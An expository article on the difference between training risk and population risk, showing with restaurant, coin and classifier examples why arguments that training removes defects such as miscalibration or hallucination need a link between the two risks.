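# Population risk and training risk in arguments about which model a learning procedure returns

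## The two risks and the argument that uses them

In machine learning, a learning procedure receives a finite set of examples, searches a class of predictive models and returns one of them. A model's training risk is its average error on those examples, and its population risk is its expected error on a new example from the same source. People who train models can calculate the training risk exactly, but they mostly care about the population risk.

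The difference matters for some arguments about what training produces. Someone names a defect that a trained model might have, such as overconfidence or a hidden goal, shows that a small change to the model would lower "the loss", and concludes that training will not return a model with that defect. But "the loss" can mean the population risk or the training risk, and a change that lowers one may raise the other.

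### A restaurant and its bookings

Suppose a restaurant manager wants to forecast the probability that the party for each booking won't show up. Each booking has a record x (party size, day of the week, time of the call) and an outcome y, which is 1 for a no-show and 0 otherwise. A model f is a rule that turns a record into a probability. The manager has n past bookings with their outcomes.

Learning theory also assumes that the n bookings are independent draws from one fixed distribution over pairs (x, y). In the textbook *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, Hardt and Recht (2021) illustrate this with repeated random draws from all eligible voters in the United States. They add that real sampling is harder, since some voters decline to respond and populations change. A restaurant has the same problem, because a new deposit policy would change who stays away. We keep the assumption here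 because the two risks can differ even when it holds exactly.

A loss is a number that scores one prediction against one outcome, lower being better. For probabilities a common choice is log loss, minus the natural log of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. A forecast of 0.2 costs 1.609 if the party stays away and 0.223 if it arrives. The definitions are then:

- Population risk: R(f) = E[loss(f(x), y)], the expected loss on a fresh example from the distribution.
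- Training risk, also called empirical risk: R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), the average loss on the n training examples.
- Generalisation gap: G(f) = R(f) − R̂(f).

It follows that R(f) = R̂(f) + G(f), which Hardt and Recht call a tautology, though a useful one. Optimisation can reduce the training risk, which leaves only the gap to worry about. The manager can calculate R̂ from the booking ledger, but calculating R requires knowing the distribution. A test set, which contains examples the procedure never used, gives only an estimate of R.

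Suppose one booking in five ends in a no-show, whatever its record contains, and the manager's sample has 20 bookings with two no-shows. About one in five samples of that size has two or fewer no-shows, so this one is not unusual. The table compares four models. Two give every booking the same probability of a no-show. The other two are lookup tables that store the exact time of each of the 20 calls. They give a stored booking probability 1 if it ended in a no-show and 0 if it didn't, and they give every other booking a default probability. The times are precise enough that no new booking ever matches an old one.

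| Model | Population risk R | Training risk R̂ | Gap G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 for every booking | 0.5004 | 0.3618 | 0.1386 |
| 0.1 for every booking | 0.5448 | 0.3251 | 0.2197 |
| Lookup table, default 0.2 | 0.5004 | 0 | 0.5004 |
| Lookup table, default 0.5 | 0.6931 | 0 | 0.6931 |

If the manager permits only models with a single probability for all bookings, the population minimiser is 0.2, the true no-show rate. The empirical risk minimiser, the permitted model with the lowest training risk, is 0.1, the no-show rate in the ledger. A different sample of 20 bookings, with five no-shows, would have made it 0.25. Any procedure that learns returns a model that depends on the sample in this way. Once lookup tables are permitted, there is no longer a single empirical risk minimiser. Both tables have zero training risk, as would a table with any other default, but their population risks differ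 considerably.

### How one risk came to stand in for the other

Hardt and Recht trace modern machine learning to a proposal by Highleyman, an early researcher in pattern recognition, to approximate the risk by its sample average. *Chervonenkis's Recollections* (2015) dates the proposal to 1962 and calls its justification "wild". Highleyman had reasoned from Bernoulli's theorem, by which the error frequency of any one decision rule converges to its error probability as the sample grows. He inferred that minimising the frequency should, in the long run, amount to minimising the probability.

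In Moscow, Khurgin and a student, Loginov, took this further and calculated that, with no restriction on the rules, about 300 observations would bring one within 10% of the true minimum and about 10,000 within 1%. Chervonenkis and a colleague, Vladimir Vapnik, had to review the paper, and a heated argument followed in the summer of 1965. Khurgin held that an estimate true for any fixed rule is true for all rules, and so for the chosen one. Chervonenkis replied that the chance of meeting someone with syphilis at random in Moscow may be one in 100,000, but it is much higher in a Moscow venereal clinic, and looking for the best rule is like going to the clinic.

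In the restaurant example, the training risk of the forecast 0.1, averaged over all possible samples of 20, equals its population risk, 0.5448. But the manager picks 0.1 only when the ledger has two no-shows, and on every such sample the forecast's training risk is 0.3251.

By July 1966 the two reviewers had drafted the result that Khurgin had accused them of demanding. They announced it in 1968 in a three-page note that Bottou (2013), in *In hindsight*, regards as the true beginning of statistical learning theory. Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971) published the proofs in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, where they studied when frequencies approach probabilities for every event in a class at once. For models, uniform convergence means that the generalisation gap is small for every model in the class simultaneously. This can easily fail, as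 it does in one of their examples, the class of all open subsets of an interval, which falls outside their sufficient conditions. For any finite sample from a uniform distribution, there is a union of tiny open intervals that contains every sample point but almost none of the probability.

*Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* later presented empirical risk minimisation as the assumption that the model with the lowest training risk has a population risk close to the lowest available. This assumption needs justification, and Vapnik argues that uniform convergence over the whole class of models is necessary and sufficient for it to hold in the limit of large samples.

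### The three-step argument

Many present-day arguments about trained models make no mention of uniform convergence. They have this form, where a perturbation is any specified change to a model, such as rescaling its confidences:

1. A simple perturbation would improve any model that has defect D.
2. The learning procedure does not leave such improvements unmade.
3. So the returned model lacks D.

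Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give an unusually clean example. A language model assigns probabilities to strings of text. Write p for the distribution that the training text comes from, p̂ for the model, and A for the set of strings to which the model gives more than some threshold probability. The defect is a mismatch, δ = |p̂(A) − p(A)|, between the total probability that the model gives to A and the true probability of A. This is a weak form of miscalibration (a calibrated forecaster's 30% events happen 30% of the time). The perturbation multiplies the probability of every string in A by a factor s and then rescales all probabilities so that they sum to one. Apart from a constant, the expected log loss becomes

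−p(A) log s + log(1 + (s − 1) p̂(A)),

and its slope at s = 1 is p̂(A) − p(A). If that is not zero, some s close to 1 lowers the loss. Kalai and colleagues conclude that local optimisation should yield a small δ, for any class of models rich enough to approximate the rescaling.

The calculation is correct. It concerns population risk, because the paper defines the loss as an expectation over p, but a training procedure has only a finite set of texts. If we replace the expectation with the training average, the same steps give a slope of p̂(A) − pₙ(A), where pₙ(A) is the fraction of the training texts that fall in A. Optimising the training risk drives this slope towards zero. Whether δ is also small depends on how close pₙ(A) is to p(A), and the trained model determines which strings A contains.

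An extreme case shows how far apart the two can be. Kalai and colleagues mention a trivial model that only reproduces random training texts. If the threshold is low enough, A is exactly the set of training texts, so p̂(A) and pₙ(A) both equal 1 and rescaling cannot lower the training risk. No other distribution over strings has a lower training risk either. But p(A) is the chance that a fresh text duplicates a training text, which is close to zero for long documents, so δ is close to its maximum. Kalai and colleagues set this model aside because it fails to estimate the distribution of text, which is a fair reason but concerns population risk. The difference between the two risks also affects their suggestion that an auditor can estimate δ by comparing training samples with the model's output. If the model was fitted to those samples, the auditor will measure the training version of the mismatch.

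In arguments of this form, the proof of step 1 is usually about population risk, because showing that a defect makes predictions worse requires a fact about true probabilities. Step 2 is plausible because optimisers are good at lowering the quantity they are given, which is the training risk. Each premise can be true of its own risk while the conclusion is false. In the restaurant example, any single forecast that differs from the true no-show rate could be changed to improve its population risk. The manager's procedure makes every possible improvement in training risk, yet it returns 0.1, half the true rate.

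Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) are open about this in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*. They prove that a model is close to calibrated if and only if no function from a certain family, applied to its output, would lower its expected loss by much. They suggest that well-trained networks have no such easy gains left. A footnote sets generalisation aside by assuming that the procedure minimises the loss directly on the population, which they consider reasonable where data are plentiful, for instance when a large language model passes over its training text once. Each update in a single pass uses new text, which gives the assumption some support in that case. Elsewhere they write that training should make models locally optimal for the training loss, whereas calibration requires local optimality for the test loss. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025)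 extends the link between loss and calibration from yes-or-no outcomes to predictions over many classes. It shows that a model close to optimal under a given family of changes is close to calibrated in a matching sense. This strengthens step 1 but not the move from training risk to population risk.

What the argument lacks is a linking premise, and one can say exactly how strong it has to be. Let T be the perturbation. Suppose that for every model with defect D the change lowers population risk by at least ε, so that R(f) − R(Tf) ≥ ε. Suppose also that the procedure returns a model f̂ whose training risk the change would lower by at most η, so that R̂(f̂) − R̂(Tf̂) ≤ η. From the definition of the gap,

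R(f̂) − R(Tf̂) = [R̂(f̂) − R̂(Tf̂)] + [G(f̂) − G(Tf̂)].

So the returned model lacks D if G(f̂) − G(Tf̂) is less than ε − η. This condition is weaker than requiring a small generalisation gap, because the gap may be large as long as the perturbation does not shrink it by much. In the restaurant example, raising the forecast from 0.1 to 0.2 shrinks the gap by 0.0811, so training risk rises by 0.0367 even though population risk falls by 0.0444. Proofs of a linking premise usually use concentration inequalities, which bound the chance that a sample average lies far from its expected value.

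### Four claims that are easy to run together

Even with the risks labelled, "training favours models without the defect" can mean several things. For a manager who uses one forecast for all bookings, they are:

- The forecast with the lowest population risk is 0.2.
- The forecast with the lowest training risk is 0.1.
- The forecast that the procedure returns has a population risk of 0.5448.
- The procedure returns 0.1, rather than some other forecast.

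The properties of a loss function help identify the population minimiser. Log loss is a proper loss, meaning that its expected value is lowest when the prediction equals the true probability, so if the class contains a model with the true probabilities, that model is a population minimiser. This result does not depend on the sample or the learning procedure. Applying it to the training minimiser requires enough data for the richness of the class, and Vapnik warns that when data are limited, even zero training error does not guarantee a small probability of error.

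Uniform convergence most directly provides a bound on the population risk of the returned model. People tend to read more into such a bound than it contains. Low population risk rules out defects that add much to the average loss, but a severe defect can add very little if it is rare. For example, a model might forecast 0.2 for every booking except those for 29 February, for which it forecasts 0.9. If bookings are spread evenly over the calendar, one in 1,461 falls on that date, and the error raises the population risk by about 0.0009, from 0.5004 to 0.5013. Hardly any practical guarantee is tight enough to exclude this model, though a restaurant would find it badly broken on 29 February.

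The class and the data do not determine which model the procedure returns. Vapnik reports results for a five-layer network that reads digits from a US postal database, with 9,709 training examples. Ordinary training, which minimised the empirical risk, gave a prediction error of 5.1%. The same architecture reached 4.1% with a training method that included a special form of weight decay (a penalty on large parameters), and 3.95% with a smoothing transformation. Bottou credits Vapnik and Chervonenkis with dividing arguments about learning into three parts: what the class of models can approximate, how well the induction principle estimates from a sample, and what the algorithm computes. Arguments that go straight from a property of the loss to the returned model tend to leave out the last two, and the leap-day model requires both. A ledger of 20 bookings almost certainly contains none for 29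 February, so this model and the plain forecast of 0.2 have the same training risk, 0.3618. If a procedure returns one of them, the choice depends on something other than the training risk.

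## What a guarantee about population risk establishes

Suppose a learning procedure can work on the population risk directly, without relying on a sample, and no simple change to the model it returns would lower that risk. The consequences are best worked out for calibration, where a model is calibrated exactly when no such change would lower its risk.

### Calibration means that no relabelling helps

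Suppose that half of the restaurant's bookings come by phone and half online, and that 10% of the phone parties and 30% of the online parties don't show up. The overall no-show rate is still 20%.

A model f is perfectly calibrated if, for every probability v that it forecasts, a fraction v of the bookings with that forecast end in a no-show, that is, E[y | f(x) = v] = v. Forecasting 0.2 for every booking meets this condition, and so does forecasting the true rates, 0.1 for phone bookings and 0.3 for online bookings. Forecasting 0.05 for phone and 0.35 for online does not, because it exaggerates the difference between the two groups.

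Post-processing replaces each forecast v with κ(v), using no other information about the booking. A proper loss is strictly proper if every forecast other than the true probability p does worse on average. Log loss is strictly proper, and so is squared loss, (y − v)², whose expected value is p(1 − p) + (v − p)².

Błasiok and colleagues prove that, for any strictly proper loss, a model is perfectly calibrated if and only if no post-processing function lowers its population risk. The proof treats each forecast value separately.

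- Suppose that f is calibrated. Among the bookings with forecast v, the event has probability v. Because the loss is proper, replacing v with κ(v) cannot lower the expected loss on those bookings. Averaging over all values of v, the population risk cannot fall either.
- Suppose that f is not calibrated. Let κ(v) = E[y | f(x) = v], the true rate among the bookings with forecast v. This replacement never raises the expected loss, and it strictly lowers it wherever κ(v) differs from v. Such forecasts have positive probability, so the population risk falls.

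In *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated*, Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2026) credit the idea to Foster and Vohra, who showed in 1998 that post-processing cannot improve a calibrated forecaster under squared loss.

The proof also identifies the best post-processing function, which makes it possible to say how much of a model's risk comes from miscalibration. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, show that for any proper loss and any number of classes, the population risk splits exactly into two parts. The calibration error is the amount that the best post-processing would remove. The refinement error is what remains, and it depends on how well the forecasts separate the cases. For the restaurant under squared loss:

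| Model | Phone forecast | Online forecast | Population risk | Calibration error | Refinement error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same forecast for all | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1600 | 0 | 0.1600 |
| Exaggerated difference | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.1525 | 0.0025 | 0.1500 |
| True rates | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1500 | 0 | 0.1500 |

The first model is perfectly calibrated and has the highest risk of the three. So the theorem rules out miscalibration, but a model that ignores everything in the booking record can still satisfy the guarantee.

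### When the gap is small but not zero

Nobody expects a trained model to be perfectly calibrated, so the approximate version matters more. It uses two quantities, both defined on the population.

The post-processing gap, pGap(f), is the largest reduction in squared-loss population risk from changing each forecast v to v + η(v). The new forecast must stay between 0 and 1, and η must be 1-Lipschitz, meaning that η(v) and η(v′) never differ by more than v and v′ do.

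The smooth calibration error, smCE(f), is the largest value of E[(y − f(x)) η(f(x))] over all 1-Lipschitz functions η with values between −1 and 1. The function η weights the model's errors, y − f(x), according to the forecast f(x). If the model is calibrated, its errors average to zero under every weighting that depends only on the forecast.

Błasiok and colleagues prove that

smCE(f)² ≤ pGap(f) ≤ 2 smCE(f).

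Both halves come from expanding a square. After the change, the population risk is

R(f) − 2E[(y − f(x)) η(f(x))] + E[η(f(x))²].

The last term cannot be negative and the expectation in the middle is at most smCE(f), so the reduction is at most 2 smCE(f). For the lower bound, take any weighting η, let β = E[(y − f(x)) η(f(x))], and add βη(f(x)) to each forecast f(x). The reduction is 2β² − β²E[η²], which is at least β² because |η| ≤ 1. (Cutting off forecasts at 0 and 1 never makes the reduction smaller.) With the best choice of η, the reduction is therefore at least smCE(f)².

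If the gap is 0.01, the smooth calibration error is between 0.005 and 0.1. A fair coin with a constant forecast of 0.6 for heads reaches the upper bound, with a gap of exactly 0.01 and a smooth calibration error of exactly 0.1. An example close to the lower bound has two equally common kinds of case, one in which the event never happens and one in which it always does, with forecasts of 0.49 and 0.51 respectively. Its gap is 0.0097 and its smooth calibration error is 0.0049.

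Because of the square, guaranteeing a smooth calibration error of at most 0.01 requires a gap of at most 0.0001. Someone who argues that training leaves no easy gains therefore has to rule out easy gains larger than 0.0001.

The second case also shows why the definition excludes sudden jumps. An unrestricted relabelling could send 0.49 to 0 and 0.51 to 1, which would reduce the squared loss from 0.24 to 0. But these forecasts are only 0.01 away from a constant forecast of 0.5, which is perfectly calibrated, so a measure based on unrestricted relabelling would jump from 0 to 0.24 over that small change. The smooth calibration error changes gradually, and it is within a factor of two of an optimistic measure of how far the forecasts would have to move, on average, to become calibrated.

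But smooth calibration gives people who act on forecasts a weaker guarantee than perfect calibration does. If we swap the two forecasts, so that the model gives 0.51 when the event never happens and 0.49 when it always does, the smooth calibration error is still only about 0.005. Someone who acts whenever the forecast exceeds one half will be wrong every time, but would be right every time if the forecasts were swapped back. Gopalan and colleagues show that this can happen at any positive level of smooth calibration error. They recover a guarantee by adding random noise to the forecasts, but it holds only against competitors whose forecasts are also noisy.

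The definition needs a further adjustment for log loss. Błasiok and colleagues give an example with two equally common kinds of case, whose true probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9 and whose forecasts are ε and 1 − ε. As ε shrinks, the smooth calibration error approaches 0.05, but the possible reduction in log loss grows without limit because the penalty for a confident mistake is so large. They therefore apply the post-processing to the log-odds, ln(v/(1 − v)), which a neural network usually computes just before its final probability, and they limit each shift to 4. With the smooth calibration error defined on the same scale, the theorem becomes 2 smCE² ≤ pGap ≤ 4 smCE. This version of the error is never smaller than the ordinary one, so if the gap in log loss is 0.01, both are at most 0.071.

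### Logistic regression on two overlapping classes

Minimising a proper loss does not in general produce calibration, even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation. According to the user guide for scikit-learn, a popular machine learning library, logistic regression returns well-calibrated predictions by default because it optimises log loss directly, but this does not hold in general.

In the counterexample from Błasiok and colleagues, each case has a single feature x. Half have y = 0, with x spread evenly between −3 and 1, and half have y = 1, with x spread evenly between −1 and 3. The true probability that y = 1 is therefore 0 when x is below −1, one half when x is between −1 and 1, and 1 when x is above 1. Logistic regression can only produce forecasts of the form 1/(1 + e^−(ax + b)), which rise in a smooth S-shape.

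By symmetry the best b is 0, and minimising the population log loss over a gives a slope of about 1.45. In the overlap, the model's forecasts rise from 0.19 to 0.81, although the true probability is one half throughout. The event happens half of the time when the model forecasts 0.7 and always happens when it forecasts 0.9.

The class contains a perfectly calibrated model, the constant forecast of 0.5. But its population risk is 0.693, compared with 0.424 for the best S-curve, so minimising population risk does not select it. Changing the best S-curve's forecasts to 0 if they are below 0.19, to 0.5 if they are between 0.19 and 0.81, and to 1 if they are above 0.81 would reduce the risk to 0.347. Logistic regression cannot make this improvement because the resulting model is not an S-curve and so lies outside the class.

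The theorem is about changes to a model that would lower its risk, whereas minimisation guarantees only that no permitted model has lower risk than the minimiser. For the minimiser to be calibrated, the permitted models must include its post-processed versions. Decision trees meet this condition, because one can post-process a tree by changing the forecasts at its leaves. Deep neural networks plausibly come close, because a few extra layers can compute a smooth function of the output.

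Błasiok and colleagues use this to derive a result about minimisers. Suppose the class is closed under the smooth post-processing functions, and that the procedure minimises squared-loss population risk plus λ times a complexity score, which post-processing raises by at most 1. If some post-processing lowered the minimiser's risk by more than λ, the post-processed model would have a lower total than the minimiser, which is impossible. So post-processing can lower the risk by at most λ, and the smooth calibration error is at most √λ.

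Another procedure chooses the size of the model as it runs. It finds the lowest population risk at one size, then at a size with room for one more post-processing step, and repeats until the extra room lowers the risk by less than α. The final gap is then at most α, and since squared loss lies between 0 and 1, the procedure takes at most 1/α rounds.

Whether a model class is rich enough depends on the distribution as well as the class, and some distributions require less than closure under every smooth function. Berta and colleagues study two equally common classes whose features follow normal distributions with opposite means and the same covariance. The true probability is then an S-curve in a linear combination of the features. Any linear model that points even roughly in the right direction becomes perfectly calibrated when its weights are multiplied by the right constant, and this leaves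 its refinement error unchanged. Logistic regression permits all such rescalings, which are the only post-processing this distribution requires.

### Two versions for language models

For language models, the rescaling argument of Kalai and colleagues shows that some factor s lowers the population log loss whenever δ, the mismatch between p̂(A) and p(A), is not zero. It does not show by how much. To find out, set the derivative to zero at a general s. The solution is

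s = p(A)(1 − p̂(A)) / [p̂(A)(1 − p(A))],

which makes the model's probability for A exactly p(A). Substituting it back gives the reduction in population risk:

p(A) ln[p(A)/p̂(A)] + (1 − p(A)) ln[(1 − p(A))/(1 − p̂(A))].

This is the relative entropy between two biased coins, which is at least 2δ² by Pinsker's inequality. So if no rescaling of A can lower the population risk by more than ε, δ is at most √(ε/2). For ε = 0.01 this is 0.071, the same figure as in the log-loss theorem above.

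However, the loss here is for a whole string. For documents of 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), a gain of 0.01 per document is 0.00001 per token. If we knew only that training had left no gain larger than 0.001 per token, the limit per document would be 1, which allows a δ of 0.6. For example, the model could give A a probability of 0.2 when the true probability is 0.8, because correcting this would gain 0.83, which is below the limit.

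Kalai and colleagues want δ to be small because they subtract it in a lower bound on how often a model produces plausible falsehoods. The set A contains the strings to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|, where E is the set of plausible errors and V the set of valid strings. Their bound is

error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ,

where the misclassification rate measures how badly that threshold separates valid strings from errors. The bound needs only this one number to be small, which makes the premise about training fairly weak. By the same token, a small δ tells us little else about the model. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model giving every string the same probability has δ = 0. In their version with prompts, a single factor s applies to all of them, so errors can cancel. A model that gives A 0.3 too much probability on half of the prompts and 0.3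 too little on the other half also has δ = 0.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* uses a finer family of changes, designed for questions whose answers can each be phrased in many ways. A collapsing function B sorts strings into classes, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. The probability of a class is the sum of the model's probabilities for the strings in it. The model's confidence on a question is the probability of the most likely class. The model is B-confidence-calibrated if, among questions on which its confidence is v, the most likely class is right a fraction v of the time.

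Any function τ from confidences to numbers between −1 and 1 defines a matching perturbation, which adjusts the model's confidence. On a question with confidence v, the perturbation multiplies the probability of every string in the top class by e^τ(v) and renormalises. By Theorem 7 of the paper, a model is perfectly B-confidence-calibrated on a distribution if and only if no choice of τ lowers its expected log loss on that distribution.

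The proof resembles the calculation for δ. If we scale the perturbation up gradually from nothing, the population risk changes at an initial rate of

E[τ(v)(v − c)],

where c is 1 if the top class is right and 0 otherwise. If no τ lowers the risk, this rate has to be zero for every τ, since otherwise either τ or −τ would lower it. It is zero for every τ exactly when the average of c at each confidence v equals v, which is the definition of calibration. In the other direction, log loss is convex in the log-probabilities, so a point where every slope is zero is a minimum.

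For example, suppose a model is right on only 60% of the questions on which its confidence is 0.7. Multiplying the probability of each string in the top class by 9/14 and renormalising lowers the confidence to 0.6. This reduces the expected log loss on those questions by about 0.023.

So far the changes apply to whole answers, but a language model generates text one token at a time. To make a Paris-type answer less likely, it has to adjust its very first token according to where each option is likely to lead. Theorem 10 gives the required adjustment. The new probability of a token is proportional to its old probability times

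1 + (e^τ(v) − 1)g,

where g is the probability that the answer will end up in the top class if the model chooses that token. Continuing the example, a first token that settles on Paris has g = 1 and receives the factor 0.643. One that rules Paris out has g = 0 and receives the factor 1. An opening such as "The", which leaves the answer as likely to be Paris as before, has g = 0.7 and receives 0.75.

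If a network can already compute v and g, the perturbation needs only a small additional circuit. It is plausible that a network can compute them when asked for the capital of France, but much less so for a long calculation, where the probable answer may not be available until most of the working is written. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect calibration on some tasks and not others, a prediction that the same researchers tested on real models. But the theorem concerns what a network can represent, and training might fail to find a change that is easy to represent.

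The equivalence between calibration and local optimality in population risk also holds for other families of changes. For full calibration, which covers the probabilities of all the classes, not just the top one, the family includes every adjustment that depends on the full list of class probabilities. With many classes, the researchers judge this family too large to learn from samples. The equivalence still holds, but it is no longer plausible that training would have made all the improvements.

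### What the theorems take for granted

Every expectation in these results is over the distribution that generates the data, a simplification that Błasiok and colleagues state in their footnote ("we avoid generalization concerns"). They have proved that the defect is present exactly when a useful change exists, which is the first step of the three-step argument and its converse. The second step, that training will have made the useful changes, has much weaker support.

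Their result for classes closed under post-processing assumes a procedure that finds the exact minimum. For ordinary neural network training, they conjecture that post-processing is a simple enough update for gradient descent to have found it by the end, though they call this "informal and speculative". *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* relies on a similar assumption that if one could easily fine-tune a language model to carry out a family of perturbations, then those perturbations would not improve its test loss after pretraining. The reasoning is that training would already have found any simple change that improved the test loss, which again treats the test loss as the quantity being optimised.

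*The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt, 2018) assumes that, with high probability over the sample, the procedure returns a model whose population risk is within ε of the lowest in its class. Under squared loss, the average calibration gap is then at most four times the square root of the sum of ε and the difference between that lowest risk and the risk of an ideal predictor. This difference reflects the limits of the class, and for a class as narrow as logistic regression it can be too large for the bound to guarantee good calibration, even if ε is small. Since ε covers error from sampling and optimisation, showing that it is small requires a separate argument about the procedure and the sample. *L₂-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error* (2025) attempts such an argument for training with a penalty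 on large parameters, using the log-odds version of the post-processing gap to bound the calibration error.

### One distribution at a time

Even if training did minimise population risk, the guarantee would hold only for the distribution that defines the risk. A model can be calibrated on one mixture of cases and miscalibrated on another. The constant forecast of 0.2 is perfectly calibrated while half of the restaurant's bookings come online. If that share rose to 90%, the no-show rate would be 28% and the same forecast would be too low, even though the model and each group's no-show rate had stayed the same.

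The same problem arises for a subgroup within the original distribution. Let S be a subgroup that makes up a fraction q of all cases, and consider a change that alters the model only on S. If it lowers the average loss within S by Δ, it lowers the overall population risk by qΔ. So if no change in the family can lower the overall risk by more than ε, we have qΔ ≤ ε, and hence

Δ ≤ ε/q.

With ε = 0.0001, a subgroup that makes up 1% of the population can still have a gap of 0.01. Under squared loss, that allows a smooth calibration error of 0.1 within the subgroup, ten times the 0.01 that the same ε allows overall. When the subgroup's share q is no larger than ε, the bound rules nothing out, because squared loss never exceeds 1. If ε is 0.001, this is true of bookings on 29 February, for which the earlier model forecasts 0.9. Relabelling 0.9 as 0.2 would correct the model but lower its squared-loss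 population risk by only about 0.0003.

The bound also requires the family to contain changes confined to S. Post-processing depends only on the forecast, so it must treat two bookings with the same forecast alike. If the manager forecasts 0.2 for every booking, no post-processing helps, and ε is zero. But online bookings have a no-show rate of 0.3, so raising the forecast to 0.3 for them alone would lower their average squared loss by 0.01 and the overall population risk by 0.005. The guarantee does not cover this change because post-processing cannot make it, so dividing ε by one half would wrongly suggest that online bookings have no gap.

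Enlarging the family can repair this. Błasiok and colleagues prove a version of their theorem in which the change may depend on the input x as well as on the forecast. This version connects local optimality in population risk with multicalibration, which is calibration within many overlapping groups. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* outlines the corresponding extension for language models. A model is B-confidence-calibrated on two separate parts of the training distribution exactly when no perturbation helps in an enlarged family where perturbations can also depend on which part a question comes from.

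Strictly, the theory applies only if training and evaluation use the same distribution. This affects how to interpret the measurements, because researchers usually test language models on trivia or mathematics questions that make up at most a small part of the pretraining data. The paper therefore assumes that each test set resembles a reasonably large part of the pretraining distribution, and that a model can easily tell which set a question belongs to. The first assumption keeps q from being too small, and the second makes the necessary changes achievable.

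Liu and colleagues have a bound for subgroups that does not require a family of changes, because they compare the model with an ideal predictor that knows both the features and the group. This is a much stronger standard than local optimality. For squared loss, the average calibration gap within a group of mass q is at most 2√(excess/q), where the excess is the model's population risk minus the ideal predictor's. This bound also divides by q, but inside a square root. The constant forecast of 0.2 falls short of the ideal predictor, with an excess risk of 0.01. The bound for online bookings is therefore 0.28, and the actual gap is 0.1.

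## How one change can lower training risk and raise population risk

A real learning procedure has only a sample of the population, so a change to a model can affect its training risk and its population risk differently. The two risks often rise or fall together. When they don't, minimising training risk can make the model worse on new cases, or rule out a change that would make it better on them.

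### Four combinations from one coin

Suppose a fair coin shows 7 heads in 10 tosses, and a forecaster who doesn't know that it is fair has to state a single probability v of heads. Under squared loss, the training risk is 0.21 + (v − 0.7)² and the population risk is 0.25 + (v − 0.5)². The training risk depends on how far v is from the observed frequency, 0.7, and the population risk on how far it is from the true probability, 0.5. A change in v can therefore lower both risks, raise both, or lower either one while raising the other.

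| Change in forecast | Training risk | Population risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.4 | falls from 0.46 to 0.30 | falls from 0.34 to 0.26 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | falls from 0.25 to 0.21 | rises from 0.25 to 0.29 |
| 0.7 to 0.5 | rises from 0.21 to 0.25 | falls from 0.29 to 0.25 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | rises from 0.21 to 0.25 | rises from 0.29 to 0.41 |

An argument that training removes a defect works only if the repair lowers both risks, as the move from 0.2 to 0.4 does. A forecaster who starts at 0.5 has no defect to repair, and minimising the training risk introduces an error by moving the forecast to 0.7. Returning to 0.5 would remove the error, but a procedure that minimises training risk will not do that.

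If the forecast moves from u to v and m is their midpoint, the training risk changes by 2(v − u)(m − 0.7) and the population risk by 2(v − u)(m − 0.5). These changes have opposite signs exactly when m lies between 0.5 and 0.7. So training does correct large errors here, and the two risks move in opposite directions only when the errors are about as large as the sampling error. With 1,000 tosses, the observed frequency would usually be within 0.03 of one half, so this range of midpoints would be much narrower.

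About 34% of samples of ten tosses are at least as lopsided as seven heads, in one direction or the other. If the frequency of heads in the sample is h, moving the forecast from 0.5 to h lowers the training risk by (h − 0.5)² and raises the population risk by the same amount. This amount is zero only when the sample has exactly five heads, which has a probability of about 25%.

### A classifier that is right too often in training

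The coin has only one unknown number, but similar reversals happen in models that make good predictions. Suppose a classifier for yes-or-no questions is right on all its training cases and 90% of new ones, and assigns the same confidence c to every answer. Its training log loss is −ln c, and its population log loss is −0.9 ln c − 0.1 ln(1 − c).

| Stated confidence c | Training risk | Population risk |
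|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.325 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.470 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.692 |

Raising the confidence c from 0.90 to 0.99 lowers the loss on each right answer by 0.095 and raises the loss on each wrong answer by 2.303. The training set has no wrong answers, so the training risk falls by 0.095. Averaged over all new cases, the right answers lower the loss by 0.086 and the wrong ones raise it by 0.230, so the population risk rises by 0.144. At a confidence of 0.999, the classifier has almost the same population risk as one that always assigns 0.5, even though it is still right on nine new cases out of ten. Its answers have not changed, so someone who monitored only its accuracy would not notice the increase in risk.

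Lowering c from 0.99 to 0.90 would make the classifier calibrated on new cases. The calibration theorem implies that this kind of post-processing exists for any miscalibrated model. But the change raises the training risk by 0.095. If we apply the same theorem to the training cases alone, the calibrated confidence is 1, because the classifier gets all of those cases right. The slope of the training loss, −1/c, is negative at every confidence, so raising c always lowers the training loss.

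The harm depends on the difference between accuracy in training and accuracy on new cases. If the classifier had been right on 90.5% of its training cases, minimising the training loss would have set c to 0.905, and the population risk would have been only about 0.0001 above its minimum. Błasiok and colleagues use this difference to explain why an earlier generation of image classifiers was poorly calibrated. Those networks fitted every example in small datasets, so a low training loss did not mean a low test loss. The researchers expect current models to be better calibrated because their datasets are so large that optimising one loss is effectively optimising the other. This explanation fits the arithmetic above, although "effectively" leaves open how large a dataset has to be.

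A common remedy is to choose the confidence using data not used in training. In the usual recipe, as Błasiok and colleagues describe it, one fits the model on the training set and then picks a simple post-processing function that minimises log loss on a separate holdout set. If the classifier is right on 893 of 1,000 holdout cases, this recipe sets c to 0.893, which brings the population risk within 0.0003 of its minimum. Applying the same recipe to the training set would set c to 1, and the first wrong answer on a new case would then have infinite log loss.

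### Corrections at the training points only

Some changes affect one risk and leave the other unchanged. If the restaurant manager replaces the forecast of 0.2 for every booking with the lookup table whose default is also 0.2, the training risk falls to zero. The population risk stays the same because no new call comes at a stored time. This is the simplest case of harmless interpolation, in which a model fits every noisy training example and predicts new ones no worse than before.

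By contrast, changing the table's default from 0.2 to 0.5 raises only the population risk. So training risk may fall a lot without any improvement on new cases, and it may stay the same when a change makes the model much worse on them.

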